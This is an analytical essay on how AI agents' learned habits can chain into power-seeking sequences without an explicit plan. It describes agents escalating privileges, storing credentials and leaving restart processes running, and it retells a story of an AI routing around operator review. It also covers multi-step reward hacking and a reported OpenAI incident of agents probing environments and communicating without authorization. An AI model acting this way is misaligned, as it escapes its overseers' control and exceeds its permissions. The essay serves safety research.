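# How step-by-step habits of AI agents can add up to effective multi-step plans over long tasks

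## Agents, heuristics and plans

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools in a loop, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. People give agents long jobs, such as repairing a program, moving a database or testing a network. Many things go wrong during a long job: a file is locked, a connection drops, or a command needs permissions the agent lacks. The agent often responds with a habit it learned in training, such as asking for broader permissions, retrying another way, or keeping a process running after the session ends.

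Any one of these responses is unremarkable. After a few dozen, though, the agent may have wide access and a set of running processes, roughly what one would expect if it had set out to gain power. According to the best-known theory of why AI systems might seek power, a system works out through planning that power would serve its goal and then pursues it. Less has been written about whether a string of habits can lead to the same result without any such calculation.

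### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. The harness, a program around the model, first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which files and connections the agent may use and when it must ask the user first, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

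Codex sends the whole history with every query, and the model starts each time from that history alone. Anything that guides the fortieth action must therefore either be in the history or be computed anew as the model processes it. Outsiders can't read all of the history because part of the model's reasoning is encrypted. When the history grows too long for the context window (the most text a model can take in and produce in one query), Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which is also partly encrypted.

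*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal description of the same pattern. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context cₜ is the sequence of observations and actions so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). *ReAct* added a second kind of action, called a thought, which is text the model writes for its own use. A thought changes only the context, not the environment. The model may use one to split the goal into parts, record progress or deal with an exception. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations, thoughts and actions in one run.

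The policy determines the next action from the past. An agent's thoughts can include a plan, but the definition doesn't require one. An agent that responds well to each context can finish a job without looking ahead. Because the context includes earlier steps, such an agent can still use a credential at step 200 that it received at step 12.

### The case for expecting power-seeking

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the standard statement of why capable AI systems might seek power. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: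 staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to stay around, because it can then act later to make success more likely. This holds even if the agent places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because computing power and money are about equally useful for very different goals. But the effort may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gain resources or that faces rivals as strong as itself. Bostrom's thesis also doesn't specify which particular actions an agent would take.

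Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of the goals on such lists can be grouped under power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power, in plain language, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a software agent, that mainly means access, credentials, computing resources and continued operation.

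Bostrom's sentence joins two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things would help with most goals, and the second is that agents will pursue those things. The first can be true without the second, since an administrator's password would help with almost any job on a server whether or not any agent notices. Thorstad's own objection to inferring the second claim from the first is that agents have several goals at once. For example, money would serve many of his purposes, but he would still not rob a bank. He also mentions, but does not pursue, the difficulty that many existing arguments for this inference treat AI systems as having goals and optimizing for them, when it may not be obvious that this describes them well.

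That assumption is common in the literature. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he expects agents with more of that skill to recognize their instrumental reasons more reliably. Tarsney's argument requires an agent with at least minimal instrumental rationality. For his formal results, he assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he concedes is a substantive assumption.

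The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, spells out what the usual story requires of the agent:

- it can search over plans and choose among them by some criterion;
- planning of this kind actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand;
- its later behaviour is coherent enough to carry the plan through;
- the plans it considers include ones that involve seeking power.

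The agent must also care about results in the world, and its concern must extend far enough into the future for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes left to finish a piece of code gains little from extra computing power that takes an hour to get. Finally, the agent must judge that seeking power is better than its best alternative, given the risk of failure and anything it would dislike doing to get that power.

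Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet several of these conditions, at least in weak forms, and that companies are building towards them because a good assistant for long projects needs to plan. This makes the planning assumption plausible. But he distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that results from planning. A language model can write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by comparing their predicted effects with those of other words. Similarly, people are able to plan but do many things without planning.

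The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose papers preceded Bostrom's, used a term closer to habit when he wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though most people have good reason to file one. His objection is fair for the agents he had in mind, but an agent that runs on habits may have only such tugs. For example, it may tend to hold on to access without ever considering why access is worth having.

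### Power plans, task plans and habits

Suppose an agent is assigned to fix a company's nightly sales report, and by morning it holds an administrator's credential that gives it far more access than the report requires. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The agent may have followed a power plan. In such a plan, the agent itself goes through Bostrom's argument. It reasons that the report will break again for causes it can't foresee, that administrator rights would let it deal with nearly all of them, and that it should get those rights now and keep them. Gaining power is one of the plan's aims, and the agent wants the credential because it is generally useful.

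Or the agent may have followed a task plan. It works out that the report uses a table that someone has moved, and that it lacks permission to point the report to the new location. The administrator's role includes that permission and is the quickest to request, so the agent requests it, changes the setting and checks that the report runs. The agent looks ahead here, but only a few steps, as far as the working report. It gains power along the way and keeps it because the task did not include handing back the credential.

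The third possibility is habit. When the system denies the agent access, the agent asks for a broader permission, because in training such requests tended to come before success. It does not work out what else the permission gives it access to. With the new permission, it reaches a second locked table and again asks for a broader one. A few rounds later, it holds the administrator's credential.

Such a habit is called a local heuristic, a learned tendency to respond to a kind of situation with a kind of action without working out the later consequences. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a simple example of how one forms. Rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens its machinery for recognizing trash, approaching it and putting it away, but need not give the system a goal that it then reasons about.

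The heuristics that matter most here respond to an obstacle encounter, a point in the trajectory where the direct way forward fails or is forbidden. Heuristics chain when the result of one heuristic's action creates the situation that triggers the next, as with the two locked tables. They are often linked by persistent state, which is anything an action leaves behind that later steps can use, such as files, notes, credentials, permissions and running processes. An overstep is an action that goes beyond the agent's authority. The agent in the example did not overstep if a person approved each request that led to the administrator's credential.

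The first two histories contain a represented plan, and the third does not. A represented plan is a sequence of future steps and their outcome that the agent encodes and that guides its present action. The agent can encode the plan in its reasoning text or in its internal activations (the numbers that the model computes while processing text). A to-do list that the agent writes down and then ignores is not a represented plan, because it doesn't guide what the agent does. A plan may also guide the agent without appearing anywhere in its text, so reading the transcript is not enough to tell the cases apart.

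Turner and colleagues call one action more power-seeking than another if it leads to states in which the agent has more power. This definition depends on where an action leads, not on how the agent chose it, so even a request made purely from habit can be power-seeking. However, they prove their theorems only for optimal policies and leave learned policies to future work.

In real trajectories, the three cases mix. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool for writing and updating a task plan, so an ordinary coding agent will often have a plan in its context. That plan might be "find the fault, repair it, run the tests" and include nothing about permissions, while every permission the agent gains comes from habitual responses to obstacles between those steps. In such a case, we need to find out whether the steps that gained power were part of the plan, since knowing that the agent had a plan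 doesn't settle this.

Carlsmith also raises, but sets aside as less central, the possibility that reinforcement might lead a system to value power for its own sake after power has proved useful often enough. If the system then plans to get power, it has a power plan with an unusual motive, but if only a tendency to take access whenever it is offered remains, the tendency is a habit.

An agent that acts from habit is not necessarily short-sighted, though the two are easy to confuse. A myopic agent chooses actions only for their immediate reward. An agent following a local heuristic may not weigh rewards at all when it acts, and the reward that formed the heuristic may have come long after the action, at the end of a training task. A habit can therefore give an agent the benefit of foresight it lacks, much as a proverb can help someone who has never thought about the reasons for it.

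A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent derails when it loses track of its task during a long run because of compounding errors, loops or forgotten instructions. Yao and colleagues saw a form of this in 2022, when their model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. A decision or training procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the reward, redirects its choices to other outcomes. For example, a thermostat is retargetable because turning the dial makes the same mechanism produce a different temperature.

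### Can habits stand in for a plan?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people in virtually every cognitive capacity, would still be dangerous if many competing heuristics governed its behaviour rather than a single goal. Such a system might not seek power indefinitely, because each heuristic would apply only in certain situations and others would counteract it.

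Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first reply that a system of that ability would plan anyway, because planning is too general and too useful to be missing. A network that learns by trial and reward may come to plan internally even without a separate planning component. They then grant, for the sake of argument, that the system cannot plan at all. Training keeps heuristics because they are useful, and power is useful for most purposes, so the surviving heuristics may well include dangerous ways of gaining it. They compare this with people, many of whom would plausibly take control over others if they safely could. Some of them might do so out of learned tendencies, without a worked-out plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems of this kind may tend less towards extremes, but say that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

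The second reply is plausible for a single heuristic. Training may favour a habit of asking for more access because it worked in the situations where it occurred. But this habit, a habit of retrying and a habit of keeping processes alive may not fit together when a new task requires them in an order that never occurred in training. An agent that runs on habit does not check each step against an intended result, as a planner does, so if its steps do add up to something, the reason must lie in how the output of one step becomes the input of the next.

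## How separate steps connect into a working sequence

A simple model of a local heuristic is a rule, C → A, meaning "in situation C, do A". For example, C might be an error message in the agent's context about a table it may not write to, and A might be a request for a role that allows writing. This rule chains with a second rule, C′ → A′, if C′ was false and doing A made it true. Neither rule has to mention the other, because A changes the environment and the results the agent gets back trigger the second rule.

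A condition can have several parts that come from different places. For example, in "the login has expired and there is a stored credential", the login expires according to the server's clock, but the agent may have stored the credential hundreds of steps earlier. Two connected steps can therefore be separated by a long stretch of ordinary work.

This rule-based model is a simplification, since a language model doesn't store a list of rules. C → A is shorthand for a policy that makes A likely in contexts of kind C. If three links each have an 80% chance of firing, that exact sequence happens only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), although other sequences may lead to a similar result.

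### A database copy

Suppose a company has an agent copy its customer database to a new server overnight. The agent learned three habits in training. When a server rejects a write, the agent asks for a role with more permissions. When a login expires, the agent stores a credential so the job can log in by itself. When something kills a job, the agent sets up a process that restarts it.

A few minutes into the copy, the new server blocks writes to one protected table. The agent asks for a role that can write to it, and the engineer on call grants the broadest role available because it is late and that one will certainly work. The login then expires during the copy, so the agent uses its new role to create and store a credential that lets the copy run unattended. After three hours, the server kills the copy for exceeding the limit on long jobs, and the agent sets up a process that restarts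 it whenever it stops.

| What the agent saw | What the agent did | What happened as a result |
|---|---|---|
| A refused write to one table | Asked for a role that allows it and received a very broad one | The copy ran until the login expired |
| An expired login | Created and stored a credential with the same broad role | The copy ran unattended until it hit the limit on long jobs |
| A killed job | Set up a process that restarts the job | The copy finished, and the process stayed in place |

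By morning the copy is complete. The agent also has a role that covers the whole server, a stored credential with that role, and a process that uses the credential and restarts if stopped. An administrator who found these could reasonably suspect that somebody wanted lasting access to the server.

But at no step did the agent represent any of the following:

- that the role would outlast the copy;
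- that the credential would carry permissions the copy didn't need;
- that a process with its own login and an automatic restart is hard to remove;
- that dealing with one obstacle would bring on the next.

For each response, the agent needed only the latest error message and its permissions at the time. The engineer approved the role, so asking for it wasn't an overstep, but restarting the job past the server's time limit probably was.

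The three steps add up partly because each habit removes an obstacle by giving the agent something more to work with. The agent doesn't habitually hand back a role when it finishes a job. It also keeps returning to the copy. If it had given up after the refused write, the login would never have expired mid-job and nothing would have triggered the other two habits. The unfinished task connects the steps, even though its description doesn't mention roles or credentials.

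Small early differences matter a great deal. If the engineer had granted a role for the one protected table, the same habits would have left behind a much less powerful credential.

### Where the order comes from

The order in which the agent used its three habits came from the server, which checked permissions within minutes, logins after an hour and job length after three hours. None of the habits included a rule about order. Herbert Simon made the general point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with the example of an ant walking across a beach. Most of the complexity in the ant's winding track comes from the beach, because the ant only has a rough sense of where its nest is and turns aside when something is in the way.

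Rodney Brooks and his students at MIT built robots on this principle in the 1980s. Their robots had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, with no central plan. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks describes Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from offices. The part that drove the wheels sent no message to the part that moved the arm. The wheels stopped when the robot had lined up with a can. When the arm's controller detected this, the arm began to reach, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers.

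Herbert's designer had chosen those triggers so that the normal result of one behaviour would set off the next. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, published in 1994, turned this kind of design into an explicit method. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules:

K₁ → a₁
K₂ → a₂
…
Kₘ → aₘ

The robot scans the list from the top and carries out the action for the first true condition. It checks the conditions continuously, so an action stops as soon as a condition higher in the list becomes true. The first condition, K₁, is the goal, and its action, a₁, is to do nothing. The programmer works backwards from the goal. K₂ is the weakest condition under which a₂ will eventually bring about K₁, and the programmer finds the remaining conditions in the same way.

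Nilsson says a list has the regression property if every action below the top normally brings about some condition higher up. The list is complete if at least one condition is true in every situation. A robot following a list with both properties always reaches its goal if it makes no errors in sensing or acting. If it makes occasional errors, it usually still reaches the goal, but later.

One of Nilsson's programs makes a robot grab a bar. The robot turns towards a zone on the bar's midline, drives there, approaches the bar and grabs it. If something pushes the robot off course, the first true condition is now lower in the program's list of rules, and the robot continues from that rule. In simulations, robots with such programs built structures out of bars. They carried on from whatever they found when another robot had done part of the work. They also started again if a finished structure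 came apart. A physical robot followed walls and corridors despite large sensor errors and people deliberately trying to confuse it.

In Nilsson's experiments, these robots built an internal model from past and present sensor readings but did not use it to work out future steps. The programmer had worked out those steps in advance, although someone watching the robots might well credit them with a plan.

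The habits in the database example happen to form a similar list:

- if the copy is complete, do nothing;
- if the copy is running, let it run;
- if something has killed the job, set up an automatic restart;
- if the login has expired, store a credential;
- if the server has refused a write, ask for a broader role.

Each of the last three actions normally gets the copy running again, and a running copy eventually finishes. The list therefore has the regression property for finishing the copy. None of its conditions concern how much access the agent has at the end, so the agent accumulates access as a side effect of a sound procedure for finishing the copy.

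Nilsson also had trouble debugging his programs. They coped so well with disturbances that they often worked despite mistakes, and some mistakes had no bad effects until a larger program used the faulty program as a part. An AI agent's habit of asking for slightly too much access could go unnoticed in the same way, because it causes no trouble in the short tasks where people check it.

### Foresight left over from training

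Nilsson arranged his rules by hand. Nobody does this for an AI agent's habits, but a learning procedure can arrange them in a similar way. Konidaris and Barto, in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (2009), introduced a method that builds a sequence of skills backwards from a goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that learn behaviour in larger units, explains the procedure. The agent first learns a skill that ends at the goal, then learns from which states this skill is likely to succeed. These states are the skill's initiation set. The next skill has that set as its goal, and the process repeats until a skill's initiation set includes the starting state.

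Training rewards an early skill in the chain only for reaching the region where the next skill works. The early skill helps the agent reach the final goal without needing any information about that goal. Konidaris and Barto found that their method improved performance on a difficult task with continuous movement. The method requires a well-defined goal state, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another overview, adds that the agent must explore well enough to find that state before it has any skills.

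The same research suggests that useful habits may not connect by themselves. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) reviews several methods for robots whose separately learned skills fail to work in sequence. Skill chaining identifies states where one skill could successfully hand over to the next, but it doesn't control where the first skill finishes. Researchers have therefore trained new skills from the states where the previous skill ended, added a bridging skill between two others, or pushed the end states of one skill towards the starting states of the next.

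Software agents may have an easier time than robots. A robot arm that leaves a cup slightly out of position can spoil the next grasp, whereas a "permission denied" message means roughly the same thing on thousands of systems, so a habit that responds to it has a very wide initiation set. The robotics results show the value of measuring how often one habit leaves the agent in a state where another works, though they don't show how well these software habits combine.

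Foresight can also hide in a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent often learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. The estimate counts later reward for less, multiplying it by a discount factor γ for each move of delay. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.5 now, which ends the task, or follow a path of three moves on which only the last move pays anything. That move pays 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct estimates are:

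- for the last move, 1;
- for the middle move, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9;
- for the opening move, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate compares 0.81 with 0.5 and starts along the path, while one that always picks the highest immediate reward compares 0 with 0.5 and stops. Both greedily compare only the actions available now, but the agent that uses the estimates behaves as though it had looked three moves ahead. With the same discount, it would also pass up the 0.5 for a reward seven moves away, worth 0.53 at the start, but not for one eight moves away, worth 0.48.

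The agent can learn these estimates by looking only one state ahead. After each move, a standard learning rule shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward received plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and each update moves the estimate all the way to that sum. The agent's first trip along the path raises the estimate for the last move to 1, the second raises the middle move's to 0.9, and the third raises the opening move's to 0.81. During those trips the agent still rates the immediate 0.5 higher, so it takes the path only when it explores.

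Once the agent has learned the estimates, it does not need to encode the route. The number 0.81 is a summary of expected reward that does not specify the steps or the outcome, so it is not a represented plan. The planning-like behaviour comes from past experience, which training has compressed into a preference for the next move.

A language-model agent usually doesn't look up such an estimate before it acts, though a habit formed under delayed reward can have a similar effect. Either one can account for later steps only in situations that resemble the agent's experience. If training included long jobs in which a broad role, a stored credential and an automatic restart together led to success, the agent's habit of asking for a broader role may reflect the value of the whole sequence. If it learned the three habits on separate tasks, they may work together during the copy only because of how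 the server works. A single run could look the same in both cases.

### Where chains break

An agent that doesn't look ahead can take a step that makes a later one impossible. Suppose the disk fills up during the copy and the agent deletes old log files, as it learned to do in training. The copy continues, but the last part of the job is to check the new database against those logs, which the agent can no longer recover. It could have avoided this by tracing the effects of the deletion through to the final check before deleting the files.

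Steps can also undo one another. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on planning programs at MIT in the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

A program that works separately on the two subgoals, A on B and B on C, has to undo the first one it completes, whichever it starts with. To put A on B, it moves C to the table and places A on B, but then it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, C is still on top of A, so it has to remove both blocks to reach A. The shortest solution starts on the first subgoal by moving C to the table, completes the second by putting B on C, and then returns to the first by putting A on B.

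A persistent agent with one habit for each subgoal eventually builds the stack. It needs five moves if it first puts A on B and seven if it first puts B on C, compared with three for an agent that plans. Here the lack of a plan only makes the agent slower. It does more harm when the agent can't reverse a step, or when two habits keep triggering each other. For example, an agent might widen permissions after a refused write and narrow them after a security warning. If the wide permissions cause the warning, the agent can alternate between the two until it runs out of time.

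Steps that acquire access are less prone to such conflicts than steps that stack blocks. An agent with a broad role can still store a credential, and after storing one it can still start a process. As long as each action adds access without removing any, no step blocks a later one, and the order matters much less. Habits may therefore be better suited to accumulating access than to many other multi-step tasks. This advantage shrinks when people notice what the agent is doing and start revoking its permissions.

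### Deep Deceptiveness

An AI agent's habits of thought can link into a sequence, just as its habits of action can. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2023) illustrates this in *Deep Deceptiveness* with a story about an imaginary AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. The AI's developers have trained it against deception, so internal mechanisms shut down any thought that looks like a step towards deceiving its human operators.

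The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions for the laboratory. It habitually simplifies its proposals and looks for flaws, because it has recently been rewarded for doing so. In the process, it notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays, and it extrapolates to a small chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years. The delays occur because the operators are reading the instructions, but the AI can't consider this explanation because thinking about operator review triggers the mechanism against deception.

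The AI can still treat the delay as an ordinary obstacle. It investigates which instructions cause delays and notices a connection with the operators, but then the mechanism shuts down that line of thought. A monitoring process restarts the stalled line of thought, which stalls again. The monitoring process then uses another trick that has worked before, translating a hard problem into an abstract form and solving it there. The operators become points in a graph, with numbers for how carefully they tend to check the AI's work. A search through the graph finds that the AI can solve the problem by waiting for a certain weekday and sending about a dozen smaller requests first.

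The mechanism against deception never reacts to the graph, because it has never had to work on such abstract descriptions. The AI has found a way around human review using habits that are all useful and innocent elsewhere. So8res calls the details fanciful and expects real systems to think quite differently. He claims more generally that deceiving the operators really would help the AI with its task, and that a system good at combining ways of thinking will tend to find such opportunities. Developers can train it to avoid particular thoughts without making it much less capable, but training it not to recombine useful ones would severely limit what it can do.

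Most of the story fits the rule-chaining model. A criticism reveals an obstacle, the obstacle prompts an investigation, and when the investigation stalls, the AI tries a new method. The last step is different because a search that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal state produces a represented plan, even if nothing in the graph is labeled "deception". The story is therefore better evidence that habits can lead an AI to a plan its safeguards don't recognize than that habits can replace planning altogether.

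Most of the comments concern the safeguard. One commenter objected that the AI devotes all its intelligence to the laboratory task and none to honesty, so its honesty is only a set of reflexes. If the AI also wanted to be honest, it would look for ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find and remove them. The commenter admitted that nobody knows how to reliably train such a desire. Another commenter doubted that punishing deceptive thoughts would produce it, arguing that a reward for completing the task gives training a clear target, while "avoid deception" covers a large and irregular set of behaviours, so the AI may come to treat its reflexes as one more obstacle. The first commenter replied that two competing desires can stay in balance without either winning.

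In a different reply, a commenter proposed a check that also covers the AI's methods, so that looking for a technicality would count as deceptive. The commenter compared this to honest business partners who refuse to have contractors carry out whatever steps a computer search recommends, because they see that this would get around their own rules. Others answered that a check thorough enough to catch every such method would need all of the AI's reasoning ability, so it would be about as hard to build as an AI that cares about honesty.

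These replies weaken the suggestion that training against deception must fail, but they don't refute the point about recombination. In the story, the AI's aversion to deception is a local heuristic. Certain thoughts trigger it, regardless of what the operators will end up believing, so a chain of other heuristics can lead to deception without triggering it. An AI that compared the result of its actions with a standard of honesty might notice the deception.

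It is unclear whether the AI in the story counts as deceptive. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish and may not be definitely true or false.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would get around its safeguard by searching a graph instead of doing something far more mundane. So8res called this a fine question and left it open. One mundane possibility is that an AI might have a habit of splitting up any request that takes too long, since shorter requests usually come back sooner. It would then send the laboratory a dozen short lists instead of one long one. If the operators checked short lists less carefully, much of the work would escape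 review, even though the AI had not searched for a plan or thought about the operators.

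## How training produces the steps

Developers train agents for long tasks largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. The reward often depends only on a program's check of the result, such as whether the report runs or the tests pass. Training then has to divide the credit for a success among what may be hundreds of actions, and a common method credits them all equally, including any overstep.

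### Dividing the credit

*Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes a typical setup. The model attempts the same task several times. Attempt j earns a reward Rʲ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then calculates an advantage Aʲ for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that GRPO, a widely used method, standardizes the final rewards:

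Aʲ = (Rʲ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R)

Finally, the program shifts the model's parameters in the direction

Σₜ Aʲ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ),

averaged over the attempts. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ) is the direction that most increases the probability of action aₜ in context cₜ. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage doesn't depend on t, so the first action in an attempt gets the same number as the last. In the *Self-Credit* setup, it applies to every token the model generated, including its reasoning. If the model wrote a plan before it acted, a success strengthens the plan-writing too.

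Suppose an agent attempts the nightly sales report eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Adding up the advantages of the attempts in which an action occurred shows roughly how hard training pushes that action up or down:

| Action | Successes with it | Failures with it | Total push |
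|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the error log | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Tidies the settings file | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses a login meant for someone else | 2 | 1 | +2.9 |
| Stops and reports that it lacks access | 0 | 3 | −1.7 |

The actual change also depends on how likely the action already was, since an action the model almost always takes can hardly become more likely. But the table shows why an irrelevant action, such as tidying the settings file, doesn't usually become a strong habit. It gets undeserved credit in one attempt and undeserved blame in others, and these roughly cancel over many attempts. The credit for using the borrowed login doesn't cancel out, because using it helped.

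Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of tracing a single reward at the end back to the decisions that mattered, and *TRCA* (2026) describes the same problem with success-or-failure rewards. Researchers have proposed many ways to assign credit more finely. The method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, in proportions that vary from step to step. On two standard sets of agent tasks, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared.

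Better credit assignment would train agents more efficiently, but it wouldn't by itself discourage them from overstepping their permissions. If the agent got the report running by using the borrowed login, a method that is good at finding the decisive step will credit the use of that login. To discourage this, the developer has to make the reward depend on whether the agent stayed within its permissions as well as on its results.

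Training can also reinforce a step that accomplishes nothing by itself but contributes to a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its training reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When Farquhar and colleagues instead trained each step only on its own reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later, the model didn't learn this strategy.

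Farquhar and colleagues found a similar result in a simple grid world, where an agent learned to block the camera that its reward depended on and then score twice. One version of this agent carried out the two steps in order by looking up the best next move each time in a table of values calculated in advance, like the estimates in the three-move example above. These environments are small and artificial, but they show that training can teach a chain of steps as a unit, including an early step that is useful only because of a later one.

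### Broken tools

The most direct evidence about oversteps in training comes from a technical report OpenAI wrote in August 2026, after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning and actions in earlier training runs and found that the models involved had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. In one training run behind the model mainly responsible for the break-in, the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose over the part of the run that OpenAI plotted. Such probing was particularly common when tools or internet access that the agent expected were missing or faulty.

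In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally running social media site and make the post's "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. Its interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely and discovered that its browser was running with administrator rights. It used this to give itself administrator rights over the whole machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

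OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but the scale of its runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. In May 2026, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files but had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to reach the internet through one of its few tools.

The formula for the advantage suggests why faulty tasks could have a large effect. If all eight attempts at an impossible task fail, they all score the same, so none has an advantage and training changes nothing. If one attempt succeeds by overstepping, it has an advantage of 2.65. The other seven each get −0.38, including any in which the agent stopped and correctly reported that the task couldn't be done. A success on a task that the agent completes half the time has an advantage of only 1. OpenAI may weight attempts differently,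 but any method that compares attempts by their results will favour the one that succeeded.

OpenAI believes that training its models to work together through a dedicated collaboration tool also led some agents to communicate in ways that weren't allowed. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents came across the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the same system to collaborate. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

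All of this comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review. The company chose which runs and examples to publish, and it was looking for behaviour it already knew about from the break-in. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI to study the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But the earlier training incidents were outside the investigators' scope, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

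The rate of probing may have risen because the model became more inclined to probe or because it became better at finding things to exploit. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the run with an otherwise identical one in which every tool worked.

Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that the details of training matter. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions used for evaluation. The models took these shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the rates differed sharply between styles of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). Training an agent to use tools therefore does not inevitably lead it to take shortcuts.

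In the timestamp example, the agent may well have made a short task plan after finding the administrator rights, by working out how they would let it change the time. The example therefore doesn't prove that the agent acted without a plan. But the reward strengthened each step in that context, whether or not the agent had reasoned its way to it. If the same obstacle comes up often enough, the model may start to take the rights without the reasoning. Training could in this way turn a plan that worked once into a habit, though we can't tell from OpenAI's trend alone whether that happened.

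### Habits and the wish for reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a model trained on reward won't necessarily end up wanting reward. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. The robot may later learn that the button updates its network. But its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button, so knowing what the button does gives the robot no reason to press it.

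If the robot trained in a blue room, a blue wall was present every time it received a reward. Few people would expect the robot to care about blue walls for that reason, and Turner thinks that a claim that it cares about reward needs the same kind of explanation as a claim that it cares about walls. The robot can come to want reward, but the most direct way is for thoughts about reward to guide its actions before the reward arrives, so that training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner also points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that pursue this as their main goal.

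On this view, reward explains how an agent acquired its habits, but the agent need not be seeking reward when it uses them. In the timestamp example, the agent produced a post with the right time, as the task required, and we can explain this without supposing that it cared about its score.

The argument applies to training methods that, like the one described above, directly adjust how likely each action is. It doesn't cover systems that explicitly search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle this.

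Turner has since acknowledged a further difficulty with language models, which learn about reward, graders and AI training from text before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts such as "the grader will want this" can therefore be present when reinforcement learning starts, and it can strengthen them like any others.

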